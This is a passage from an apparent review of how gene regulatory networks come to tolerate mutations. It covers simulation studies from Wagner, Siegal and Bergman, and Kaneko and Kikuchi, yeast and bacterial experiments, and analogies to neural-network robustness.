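*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*)),

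where *f* returns +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one.

Development starts from a fixed pattern of activity and applies this rule repeatedly. If the pattern stops changing, the final pattern is the organism's phenotype (its observable traits). If it never settles, development has failed. The table of weights is the genotype, and a mutation replaces one weight with a new random value.

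A network of three genes is enough to show how a mutation can be harmless. Suppose the adult pattern is (+1, +1, −1), and each weight is the product of the adult values of the two genes it connects, including the weight for a gene's effect on itself. Development starts from (+1, −1, −1), with gene 2 in the wrong state. Gene 2 receives +1 from gene 1, −1 from itself and +1 from gene 3. The total is +1, so gene 2 switches on and the network reaches its adult pattern in one step.

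If a mutation lowers the weight from gene 1 to gene 2 from 1 to 0.2, gene 2's total input is still positive and the adult pattern doesn't change. If the mutation lowers the weight to −0.5, gene 2 stays off and the network stays in its starting pattern. Yet the adult pattern could survive this mutation, because once gene 2 is on, its input would still be +1.5. A network therefore has to tolerate mutations throughout development as well as in its adult pattern.

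With neurons in place of genes, Wagner's equation is the update rule of a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another. It is also the rule of the Hopfield network, except that all the genes update at once and the weights need not be symmetric. Symmetric weights guarantee that a Hopfield network settles when its units update one at a time, but a gene network has no such guarantee. If gene 1 activates gene 2 while gene 2 represses gene 1, and neither has any other input, the two genes cycle through all four combinations of on and off forever. Requiring a network to develop to a stable state therefore rules out many networks.

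Wagner selected networks for producing a particular adult pattern and found that they evolved to tolerate mutations. He also found that random networks that settled faster tended to be less sensitive to mutation, even before any evolution.

### Evolution without a target

In *Waddington's canalization revisited*, Siegal and Bergman (2002) asked whether selection for a particular pattern was necessary. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes, for 400 generations. They replaced Wagner's sharp threshold with a steep S-shaped curve, which includes his threshold as a limiting case.

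Every population began as 500 copies of one random network that could settle. Its adult pattern became the target. An individual's fitness was exp(−*D*/*σ*), where *D* is essentially the share of genes in the wrong state and a smaller *σ* means stronger selection. Networks that had not settled after 100 steps had a fitness of zero, whereas Wagner had given such networks a low but nonzero fitness. Parents mated at random, and for each gene the offspring inherited all the weights acting on that gene from one parent. Each offspring then received an average of 0.1 new mutations.

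To measure robustness, Siegal and Bergman changed one weight at a time, ten times for each individual, and recorded how much the adult pattern changed. They compared four kinds of selection.

| Selection for the target pattern | Fitness with one gene in ten wrong | What happened to mutational sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (*σ* = 0.1) | 0.37 | Fell dramatically within a small number of generations |
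| Intermediate (*σ* = 1) | 0.90 | Fell about as quickly |
| None | 1 | Still fell, while adult patterns drifted away from the founder's |
| None, with every mating pair sure of a stable offspring | 1 | Still fell, while adult patterns drifted |

The last case removes an advantage that remains in the third. If offspring that can't settle die, parents whose offspring usually settle leave more descendants. Siegal and Bergman call this fertility selection, and they eliminated it by letting each chosen pair keep producing offspring until one settled.

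They then varied the share of possible connections that were present, again without a target pattern, and ran 100 simulations each at 14.4, 40 and 75 percent. The more densely connected the networks were, the less sensitive to mutation they ended up. This was because the dense networks responded more to repeated selection for stable development, not because they started out especially robust.

In the dense networks, the share of mutations that left a network able to settle rose from 73 to 95 percent. That increase alone could lower measured sensitivity, since a network that never settles counts as having moved far from its adult pattern. Sensitivity still fell significantly when Siegal and Bergman excluded the unstable mutants, so the evolved networks were also better at keeping the same pattern.

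Siegal and Bergman conclude that selection for a particular trait value should no longer be the default explanation of canalization. They acknowledge that natural cases in which development must reach a stable state, but any stable state will do, are hard to think of, though they suggest that a species colonising territory with almost unlimited resources might come close. More generally, they argue that selection for a target always includes selection for reaching some stable state, and that this second kind of selection may produce most of the canalization. Their results support this, because canalization did not evolve noticeably faster under strong selection for the target than under intermediate selection, although the four cases in the table come from a single founder that they present as typical.

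### Stability as a hidden pressure

de Visser and colleagues classify this result as intrinsic because the robustness did not evolve in response to environmental disturbance or random noise in development. They leave open whether stable gene networks are robust in general.

The label is debatable, because networks that fail to settle die, which is the strongest possible penalty. Mutation also makes failure a constant risk, since about one offspring in ten carries a new mutation, or about 40 in a line of descent over 400 generations. Networks that mutations easily destabilise will lose more of their descendants. This amounts to training for stability with injected faults. In the third case, then, the ability to remain stable after mutation was adaptive in de Visser and colleagues' sense, and only the ability to keep the same pattern was a side effect.

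The fourth case was supposed to remove this pressure, but discarding unstable mutants may have left another. Suppose that in a single asexual lineage, each parent produces offspring until one reaches a stable state. New weights come from the same random distribution as the founder's, so mutation itself doesn't tend to make the network better or worse. Discarding the unstable offspring favours robust networks, but only slightly. In the long run, a network that no mutation could destabilise would be only about a tenth more common than an otherwise equally likely network that every mutation destabilised. On this reasoning, the discarding could not by itself produce a dramatic rise in robustness.

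The rest probably comes from sexual reproduction. Offspring inherit some genes' weights from one parent and some from the other, and when the parents differ, this can change the network far more than a single mutation. Only combinations that settle survive, so a set of weights lasts longer if it works with many different partners. Networks that tolerate such mixing should also tolerate many mutations. Félix and Wagner likewise note that frequent recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes, may favour mutational robustness.

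Siegal and Bergman report that Wagner's results hardly changed when he prevented recombination. But his simulations selected for a target and, in effect, for parents with robust offspring, and either kind of selection could have produced robustness without recombination. An asexual version of the fourth case would test whether discarding unstable networks is enough to produce robustness.

Some of the robustness in the simulations owed nothing to this history of selection. In the dense networks, 73 percent of mutations left stability intact before evolution began, which is the experiment's closest measure of the robustness that comes with being a stable network. The figure rose to 95 percent over many generations in which mutations and mating tested the networks, so the rise can't be attributed to stability alone. The experiment does show convincingly that robustness can evolve in this model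 without selection for any particular adult pattern.

### Gene networks as memories

If a gene network follows the same rule as a Hopfield network, it could store several adult patterns in the same weights. In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014) reported that simulated evolution can produce such storage. Their networks formed a distributed associative memory of phenotypes that selection had favoured in the past. The networks could rebuild a complete adult pattern from a partial or corrupted embryonic one, and sometimes combined parts of old patterns into new ones.

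The reason is that selection can change weights in the same direction as a learning rule would. Suppose selection favours a pattern in which gene 1 is on and gene 4 is off. Any mutation that makes gene 1 repress gene 4 more strongly helps produce this pattern reliably. In general, a helpful change to *w*ᵢⱼ has the same sign as *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, the product of the two genes' favoured values. Neuroscientists call this kind of learning Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, and the Hopfield network's storage rule is an example. If the environment alternates between two conditions that favour different patterns, the changes for both can build up in the same weights.

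In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) extend the idea into a general theory. They argue that natural selection acting on relationships between genes is functionally equivalent to learning in a neural network. The equivalence concerns how the weights come to hold information, so it does not show whether that information survives damage.

A network of four genes shows the difference. Suppose it stores the patterns (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1) by the Hebbian rule, with no gene acting on itself. For most pairs of genes, the contributions from the two patterns cancel, leaving only mutual repression between genes 1 and 4 and between genes 2 and 3. Both patterns depend on all four of these weights, so the storage is fully superposed. But each gene has only one regulator. If the connection from gene 4 to gene 1 disappears, nothing controls gene 1 in either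 pattern. Superposed storage protects a memory only when each gene has enough regulators to average over.

### Damaging a developmental memory

In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of memory directly. They pointed out that development is harder than ordinary recall because the network must turn each embryonic pattern into its own adult pattern and then maintain it. They used a modified Hebbian rule to construct weights that should achieve this, and compared them with weights that evolved by mutation and selection.

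Larger constructed networks could reproduce proportionally more developmental pathways with an average correlation of 0.95. Each extra 100 genes added 2.4 to 5.9 pathways, and the gain was larger when fewer genes were active in each pattern. A Hopfield network gains 13.8 patterns per 100 extra units, but the comparison is rough because the task and the measure of success both differ.

The evolutionary test used 100 genes and three pathways, with ten genes active in each embryonic or adult pattern. The environment switched at random among the three pathways whenever the population had mastered the current one, or after 10,000 generations. Averaged over 300 runs, the evolved weights mostly had the same signs as the constructed ones. The main exception was that most genes evolved to repress themselves.

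Szilágyi and colleagues then found that the networks tolerated errors in the embryonic pattern very well, random noise on every weight moderately well, and deleted connections only to a limited extent. Watson and colleagues also reported recovery from poor input, but, as in neural networks, such recovery is weak evidence that a network tolerates lost connections.

Evolved networks were also much less robust to deletions than constructed ones. Szilágyi and colleagues explain that evolution had spread the load less evenly over the weights, as ordinary training can in a neural network.

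The networks tolerated deletions poorly even though many of their connections had almost no effect. In this model, an inactive gene has an activity of 0 instead of −1, so it exerts no influence. Only 38 of the 100 genes are active in any of the six patterns, so the weights from the other 62 hardly matter, and a random deletion would usually remove one of these. Some of the networks' tolerance must therefore come from idle connections rather than from distributed storage.

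Szilágyi and colleagues call the overall decline graceful degradation, by which they mean that performance falls slowly at first and then rapidly beyond a critical level of damage. The gene networks resembled a dense Hopfield network in this respect, and they became more fragile as they stored more pathways.

### How much of the likeness carries over

In *Multifunctionality and Robustness Trade-Offs in Model Genetic Circuits*, Martin and Wagner also found that storing several patterns reduces robustness. They required networks of 12 genes to develop correctly from two different starting patterns. In a sample of 1,042 networks that could do both, the median network kept any given function after about half of all single changes to its connections, but kept both after only a quarter. This is roughly what one would expect if each change affected the two functions independently. However, they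 found no general trade-off between the two functions, as networks in which one was more robust did not tend to be more fragile in the other.

Their networks also varied widely in robustness. In the most robust, 69 percent of changes left both functions intact, compared with under 3 percent in the least robust. A network in this model can therefore perform both functions and still have very little robustness, which counts against any claim that working gene networks must be robust.

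Martin and Wagner propose a design rule for robust gene networks that resembles Hebb's rule. Genes whose activity is the same at the start and end of development should push every other gene towards its final state, while the influences of genes that change should roughly cancel. Networks closer to this design were more robust, but the correlation was only 0.37, so the rule leaves much of the variation in robustness unexplained.

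There is little evidence that living gene networks store past phenotypes in this way. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (2024) offers the ant genus *Pheidole* as an example. Researchers induced several species to produce a caste of unusually large "supersoldiers" in the laboratory, and the review cites this as evidence that the ants had kept the developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. The ants may well have kept it, but the experiment doesn't show how they store it. A dedicated set of genes controlled by a single switch, which would be closer to a local code, could produce the same result.

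*On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* (2024) notes that an earlier model of gene-network memory needed a mutation to recall a different stored phenotype. It adds a gene that senses the environment. In the simulations, this gene evolved into a switch that selects among stored phenotypes without genetic change. However, if the sensor gene is the only link to the environment, the whole memory depends on one part, much as some language models depend on a single weight.

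The type of damage also differs, because a mutation in Wagner's model changes only one connection, which is a mild test even for a neural network. Siegal and Bergman left out mutations in the part of a gene that specifies its product, although these could alter the gene's effects on all its targets at once. Deleting a gene is the closest equivalent to removing a neuron, because it eliminates every connection into and out of the gene.

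## Tests of the hypothesis in simulated and living gene networks

A gene network may tolerate mutations because most networks that perform the same function do, or because mutation and selection led to an unusually tolerant one. Simulations can separate these explanations by comparing two sets of networks that perform the same function equally well. Researchers evolve one set and draw the other at random from all the networks that can perform the function. The random set shows how much tolerance comes with the function itself. Any further tolerance in the evolved set must come from the evolutionary process.

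### Networks with the same output

In *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007) began with random networks in a version of Wagner's model. They counted a network as viable if it developed from a given starting pattern to a given adult pattern. Only about five in a billion random networks with 20 genes and 200 connections were viable. For each viable network, they calculated the share of single changes to its connections that left it viable.

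In a sample of 10,000 viable networks with 20 genes, this share ranged from 0.3 to 98 percent, although every network turned the same starting pattern into the same adult pattern. The spread was no narrower in networks with more genes. As with Martin and Wagner's networks, knowing that a network performs the function does little to predict its tolerance. Speed of development, which Wagner had already linked to tolerance, is a better predictor. In 40-gene networks, tolerance had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how quickly the network settled, probably because a longer path to the adult pattern gives a mutation more chances to divert development.

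Such a wide spread leaves plenty of room for evolution, provided that a lineage can get from a fragile network to a tolerant one by single changes while remaining viable. With five genes and six or seven connections, only 37,338 of about 63 million possible networks were viable, yet a random walk that changed one connection at a time and never left the viable set reached all of them. With six genes, 0.2 percent of viable networks had no viable neighbour. If the same number of viable networks had been scattered at random among all possible networks, at least 98.8 percent would have had none.

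### Why tolerant lineages spread

*Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) showed how a population can become more tolerant of mutations even when tolerance doesn't make an individual fitter. It considered a set of equally fit genotypes surrounded by much less fit ones. More of a tolerant individual's mutant offspring survive, and those offspring also tend to have many viable neighbours, because one neighbour is the parent's genotype and other viable genotypes often lie nearby.

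Suppose five genotypes work equally well, and each has four possible mutations. One genotype, the hub, can mutate into any of the other four. Each of the others can mutate into the hub, but its other three mutations are fatal. If the population were spread evenly across the five genotypes, the average individual would have 1.6 viable neighbours.

An even spread doesn't last in a large population. Suppose two individuals have the hub genotype and one has each of the four outer genotypes, and each individual produces one offspring for every possible mutation. The outer individuals produce four surviving offspring with the hub genotype, and the hub individuals produce two with each outer genotype. Of the 12 survivors, a third have the hub genotype and a sixth have each outer genotype, the same proportions as in the parents. At this equilibrium, the average individual has two viable neighbours,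 25 percent more than under an even spread.

In general, if *P*ₛ is the share of the viable population with genotype *s*, the equilibrium satisfies

*d* *P*ₛ = Σ *P*ₜ,

where the sum covers the viable neighbours *t* of genotype *s*, and *d* is the average number of viable neighbours in the population. Mathematically, *d* is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which genotypes are neighbours. The mutation rate doesn't appear in the equation. A lower rate weakens the advantage of tolerant genotypes, but it also slows the rate at which their descendants mutate away from them, so the two effects cancel.

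The gain disappears if the population is so small, or mutations so rare, that each mutation either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one arises. The whole population then has one genotype at a time. Every mutation from the hub is viable, but three in four from an outer genotype are fatal, so the population stays at an outer genotype four times as long as at the hub. It visits the hub more often than any other genotype, but because each stay there is shorter, it spends equal time at all five in the long run.

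Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into a particular shape to replicate quickly. They mapped a connected set of 51,028 sequences that folded correctly. Each sequence had 54 possible single mutations, of which 12.0 were harmless on average. The theory predicted that a large population would evolve to average 15.7 harmless mutations, 31 percent more, and simulated populations of 10,000 reached that figure whether they started from fragile or tolerant sequences. Populations gained almost nothing when their size multiplied by the mutation rate was below 1, and they showed the full gain when that product reached about 500.

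The same process occurs in gene networks. Ciliberti and colleagues calculated that networks in large populations selected only for viability tolerate a larger share of changes, on average, than random viable networks do. The ratio between the two averages grew with the number of genes, reaching about three at 40 genes. Since no network can tolerate more than 100 percent of changes, the random 40-gene networks must have tolerated at most about a third on average.

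### Evolved and random networks at equal fitness

Kaneko and Kikuchi (2022), in *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype*, made the comparison for networks whose performance varies by degree. Each network had 32 genes and 80 connections. One gene received a signal and another produced the output. Fitness ranged from 0 to 1 and was the difference in the output gene's activity between no signal and a full signal.

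Only about one random network in 10¹⁶ had a fitness of at least 0.99, so drawing networks at random would never have found one. Kaneko and Kikuchi instead made random changes to networks and accepted or rejected them by a rule that made every level of fitness appear about equally often. This gave them roughly 50,000 networks in each of 100 narrow bands of fitness, and the networks within a band were close to a random sample. For the evolved set, they simulated populations of 1,000 networks. In each generation they kept the fitter half, copied it, and moved one randomly chosen connection in every copy. They did 100,000 runs of 150 generations each and traced the ancestors of the fittest network at the end of each run.

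They then deleted each network's connections one at a time and counted a connection as essential if its loss lowered fitness below 0.8.

| Networks with a fitness of about 0.99 or more | Random | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Most common number of essential connections, out of 80 | 15 | 3 |
| Networks with no essential connection | 0.4% | Over 2% |
| Networks with only one path from input to output | 4% | 0.1% |

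The most common random network could lose any one of 65 of its connections (81 percent) without serious harm. The most common evolved network could lose any one of 96 percent. Most of this tolerance came with the ability to perform the function, but evolution removed about four fifths of the remaining weak points.

The two sets were equally tolerant below a fitness of about 0.5. Kaneko and Kikuchi explain that connections start to differ in importance only at higher fitness, when some hardly matter and the loss of others nearly destroys the function. From then on, a lineage with 15 essential connections loses about 19 percent of its copies to mutation, compared with 4 percent for a lineage with three.

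The structure of the evolved networks doesn't fully explain their tolerance. They had about as many genes that could influence the output as the random networks did, and the same small circuits appeared about as often in both. The evolved networks usually had more paths from input to output, which should help, but they had fewer essential connections even compared with random networks that had the same number of paths.

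A further simulation separated tolerance from improvement in function. Kaneko and Kikuchi treated any fitness above 0.99 as 0.99, so once all the surviving networks reached this level, none could gain fitness by functioning better. At that point the number of essential connections still varied widely. After about 2,000 more generations it had settled, with a most common value of two or four, depending on the run. The tolerance must have come from the repeated elimination of copies that mutations had ruined.

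These results support both the intrinsic and the adaptive hypotheses. The tolerance of the random networks is intrinsic, while the extra tolerance is adaptive in de Visser and colleagues' sense because it evolves in response to harm from mutations. It counts as adaptive even though it needs no special protective gene and isn't part of the fitness measure.

How much of a network's robustness is intrinsic depends on what the network has to do. The intrinsic share was large in Kaneko and Kikuchi's networks and much smaller in the 40-gene networks of Ciliberti and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kaneko and Kikuchi's networks need only one output gene to respond correctly, whereas the 40-gene networks need every gene to be in the right state.

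The adaptive share is probably smaller in nature than in Kaneko and Kikuchi's simulation, where every new copy carried a mutation. As in the dispute over dominance, the advantage of tolerance can't exceed the mutation rate, which is 0.04 percent for 40 genes that each mutate once in 100,000 copies. If the figure of 500 from the RNA simulations applies to gene networks, the full effect would require a population of more than about a million. Many bacteria have populations well above that size, but many large animals don't.

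Selection for tolerance may also influence which traits evolve. Kaneko and Kikuchi found that nearly all the fittest networks were bistable, that is, able to settle into either of two states under the same conditions. Many of the bistable networks were fragile, and evolving populations became bistable at a higher fitness than expected from the random sample. In *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, Kikuchi (2024) extended the method to three types of response that can be equally fit, expecting evolution to favour some of them because they tolerate mutations better.

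A laboratory experiment also supported the theory, though it used a protein instead of a gene network. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, repeatedly mutated the gene for an enzyme and kept the variants with at least 75 percent of the original activity. They tested one mutant per generation for 25 generations in each of 22 small populations, and 435 mutants per generation for 15 generations in one large population. At the end, 50 percent of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39 percent from the small ones.

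The figure had been 48 percent at the start, so most of the gap arose because the small populations lost tolerance. This is consistent with the theory, because Bloom and colleagues had already evolved the starting enzyme for 16 generations in a similar way to the large population, so it may have been close to that population's equilibrium. The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one large population, so it can't show how much such populations differ by chance.

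### Does resistance to noise bring resistance to mutation?

The congruent hypothesis requires robustness to the environment and robustness to mutation to be correlated. In a sample of 1,000 viable networks with 20 genes, Ciliberti and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between a network's tolerance of mutations and its chance of reaching the right adult pattern when one gene started in the wrong state.

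*A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) repeats an influential simulation study by Kunihiko Kaneko (a different Kaneko from the one above). The original paper left out some of the simulation's procedures and settings, but the new simulations reproduced its main qualitative results, including the relationship between robustness to noise and robustness to mutation. This makes an error in the original less likely, but because both studies use the same model, it doesn't show that the relationship holds more widely.

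A correlation also doesn't establish whether the two can evolve separately. Le Rouzic (2021) examined this in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, using five measures of robustness in six-gene networks. Two measured how much gene activity changed after noise, one at the start of development and the other at the end. Two more did the same for mutations, and the fifth measured how stable the final pattern was. Across 10,000 random networks, all five were positively correlated, at about 0.62 to above 0.97. A single dimension, in effect general robustness, accounted for 82 percent of the variation.

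Le Rouzic then simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 10,000 generations, selecting for or against each of the five measures of robustness while also selecting for target activity levels in three genes. Each measure changed when selected on, and the other four changed in the same direction by 10 to 100 percent as much. When he selected for more of one kind of robustness and less of another, populations could still evolve that way, but more slowly when the two were closely linked.

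Some kinds of robustness could also evolve much further than others. Selection in opposite directions could make populations differ by as much as 11 orders of magnitude in their sensitivity to early noise, but only 10- to 100-fold in their sensitivity to mutations. A population might therefore become extremely resistant to noise while gaining only modest protection against mutations.

This supports a weaker form of the congruent hypothesis, in which mutational robustness can evolve as a side effect but doesn't have to. Le Rouzic also cites 2018 work by Odorico and colleagues, in which networks only had to maintain a stable state, not reach it from a different one. These networks became more tolerant of mutations and more sensitive to the environment. Le Rouzic's simulations show which combinations can evolve, but not which pressures made real organisms robust, because directly rewarding robustness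 is artificial.

*Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* compares 4,656 yeast strains, each missing one gene. For each gene, it counts the environments in which yeast needs that gene to grow, and the other genes whose additional loss would be fatal. The two counts had a rank correlation of 0.39, so genes that protect yeast against harsh conditions also tend to protect it against mutations, as the congruent hypothesis predicts. But a gene that does many jobs would score highly on both counts even if it had no buffering role, so the correlation is fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism. It also doesn't show which kind of protection evolved first.

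### Deleting and rewiring genes in living cells

Researchers can't compare random and evolved networks in living organisms, because all organisms have evolved, but they can still test how much damage the organisms' networks tolerate. The best-known result is that about 80 percent of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time with no obvious effect on growth in a rich medium.

This figure exaggerates yeast's robustness, because some of those genes may not be needed in a rich medium. In 2008 researchers tested yeast deletion strains in 1,144 assays with different chemicals and environmental stresses, and 97 percent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one. With so many assays, the 97 percent figure depends on how strict the threshold is. A false positive rate of one in a thousand assays would flag about two thirds of genes by chance. Even so, the contrast with 80 percent is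 large. As with the compressed image classifiers that failed on rare images, a test under ordinary conditions can miss serious losses. For this reason, Félix and Wagner stress that any claim of robustness should specify the disturbance.

Another test is to add connections. Also in 2008, researchers gave the bacterium *Escherichia coli* 598 new combinations of genes, each joining the control region of one gene to the coding region of a gene for a regulatory protein. The regulator then responded to signals that normally control a different gene. The bacteria tolerated about 95 percent of the additions, and very few of the additions changed the bacteria's growth.

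However, the bacteria kept all their original genes and connections, so the experiment shows how well the network tolerates extra signals, not lost parts. Normal growth can also hide changes inside the cell. *The propagation of perturbations in rewired bacterial gene networks* measures gene activity across the genome in 85 of these rewired networks. The disturbance varied widely in size and tended to be larger when the added regulator had many connections or a strong control region. The network evidently doesn't spread its load evenly over its regulators.

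The timing of such tests also matters, because bacteria can repair a network by evolving. *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (Taylor and Rice, 2026) reviews almost a decade of experiments in which regulators in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* took on new functions. Certain regulators tended to do so first. A regulator's ability to take on a new function depended on how much of it the cell made, how easily a mutation could adapt it, and whether it already bound weakly to other regulators' targets. This weak binding is a form of interference, and it gave evolution a starting point for new functions. Such recovery corresponds to retraining a damaged neural network, so it isn't evidence that the original network tolerated the damage.

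### Copies, or different genes that share the work

A cell may be able to do without a gene because it has a duplicate that does the same job, which is called redundancy. In distributed robustness, different genes contribute to the same function and together make up for the loss. Compared with neural networks, redundancy resembles a local code in which each item has its own copies, while distributed robustness is closer to a distributed code.

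In 2005 Andreas Wagner reviewed large-scale deletion studies and evidence that duplicate genes diverge in function. He concluded that distributed robustness is at least as important as redundancy. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* attributes most of the compensation in yeast to unrelated genes and only a small fraction to duplicates.

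Other estimates give duplicates a larger role. A genome-wide analysis of yeast found that deleting a gene was significantly more likely to be harmless if the gene had a duplicate, particularly a similar one. It estimated that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions without a visible effect. A later comparison of several organisms found that duplicates contribute only slightly to robustness, and that their contribution varies between species.

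If deleting a gene that has no duplicate does no harm, other genes may be compensating, or the cell may not need the gene under those conditions. The assays with many chemicals and stresses suggest that the second explanation is common, so estimates that attribute all such cases to distributed robustness are probably too high.

Deleting two genes together is a better test. If each loss is harmless alone but the two together are fatal, one gene must have been compensating for the other. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, used such interactions to study about 500 pairs of duplicate genes. They found that duplicates must overlap in function to protect each other, although earlier work had puzzlingly reported little overlap between such pairs. This makes redundancy easier to identify than it had seemed.

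Distributed robustness requires alternative routes through the network. Wagner and Wright (2007), in *Alternative routes and mutational robustness in complex regulatory networks*, examined two large gene regulation networks and 15 signaling networks within cells. In all of them, a regulator could usually influence its target through several chains of intermediates. One route could therefore compensate for the loss of another, but this doesn't establish that such compensation happens, since a route may be too weak to replace another or may have the opposite effect.

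Simulations suggest how parts whose functions overlap only partly can still compensate for one another. Suppose a cell has three tasks, *a*, *b* and *c*, and four proteins. The first can do only *a*, the second *a* or *b*, the third *b* or *c*, and the fourth, a spare, only *c*. If the first protein is lost, the second can switch from *b* to *a*, the third from *c* to *b*, and the spare can take over *c*. The spare for *c* has thus made up for a loss in *a*, whereas in a system with exact duplicates it could protect only *c*.

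In the simulations in *Networked buffering*, systems with partial overlap were more robust than those with exact duplicates. But the advantage disappeared when only proteins directly related to the lost function could change what they did. In the example, the second protein could then cover *a*, but nothing would replace it at *b*. The robustness depended on the whole chain of substitutions, much as a distributed neural code depends on many units sharing the same spare capacity. The simulations assume that proteins can change tasks as needed, which may be harder for real proteins.

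### The cost of extra connections

Siegal and Bergman's densely connected networks evolved to be the least sensitive to mutation, which suggests that more connections mean more robustness. Robert Leclerc objected in 2008 that every connection is also a target for mutations. A dense network may be less likely to fail after any one mutation, but it also mutates more often, so a sparse network could be more robust overall.

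If a network has *K* connections, each mutates with a small probability *u*, and a share *h* of these mutations is fatal, the chance that an offspring escapes a fatal mutation is about

exp(−*uKh*).

The important quantity is therefore *Kh*, the number of vulnerable connections, not the share *h* alone. Siegal and Bergman's dense networks had 75 connections, and by the end about 5 percent of mutations left them unable to settle, which gives *Kh* = 3.75. A network at their lowest density, with about 14 connections, would do equally well if 26 percent of its mutations had that effect. Their simulations gave offspring the same average number of mutations at every density, so the extra connections in dense networks did not bring extra mutations.

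The objection also applies to any measure that reports only the percentage of harmless changes. A network with ten connections, three of them essential, tolerates 70 percent of single deletions. Adding 90 connections that do nothing would raise the figure to 97 percent, but the same three deletions would still be fatal. The yeast figure of 80 percent has the same weakness, because it rises with every gene the cell doesn't need in a rich medium.

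Some of the evidence for evolved robustness avoids this problem. Kaneko and Kikuchi's random and evolved networks all had exactly 80 connections, so the drop from 15 essential connections to three was a real reduction in the number of targets. Calculations that remove a fixed fraction of a neural network's units also account for the problem, since larger networks lose more units.

Density may also matter less than the debate suggests. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, varied both the structure of simulated networks and the mutations they faced. The rate and size of mutations affected how much tolerance evolved more than most features of the network did, including its size and complexity. Networks also evolved much more tolerance when selection favoured genes that were fully on or fully off than when it favoured intermediate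 activity. This is probably because a gene's response curve is flat at both extremes, like that of Piuri's S-shaped units.
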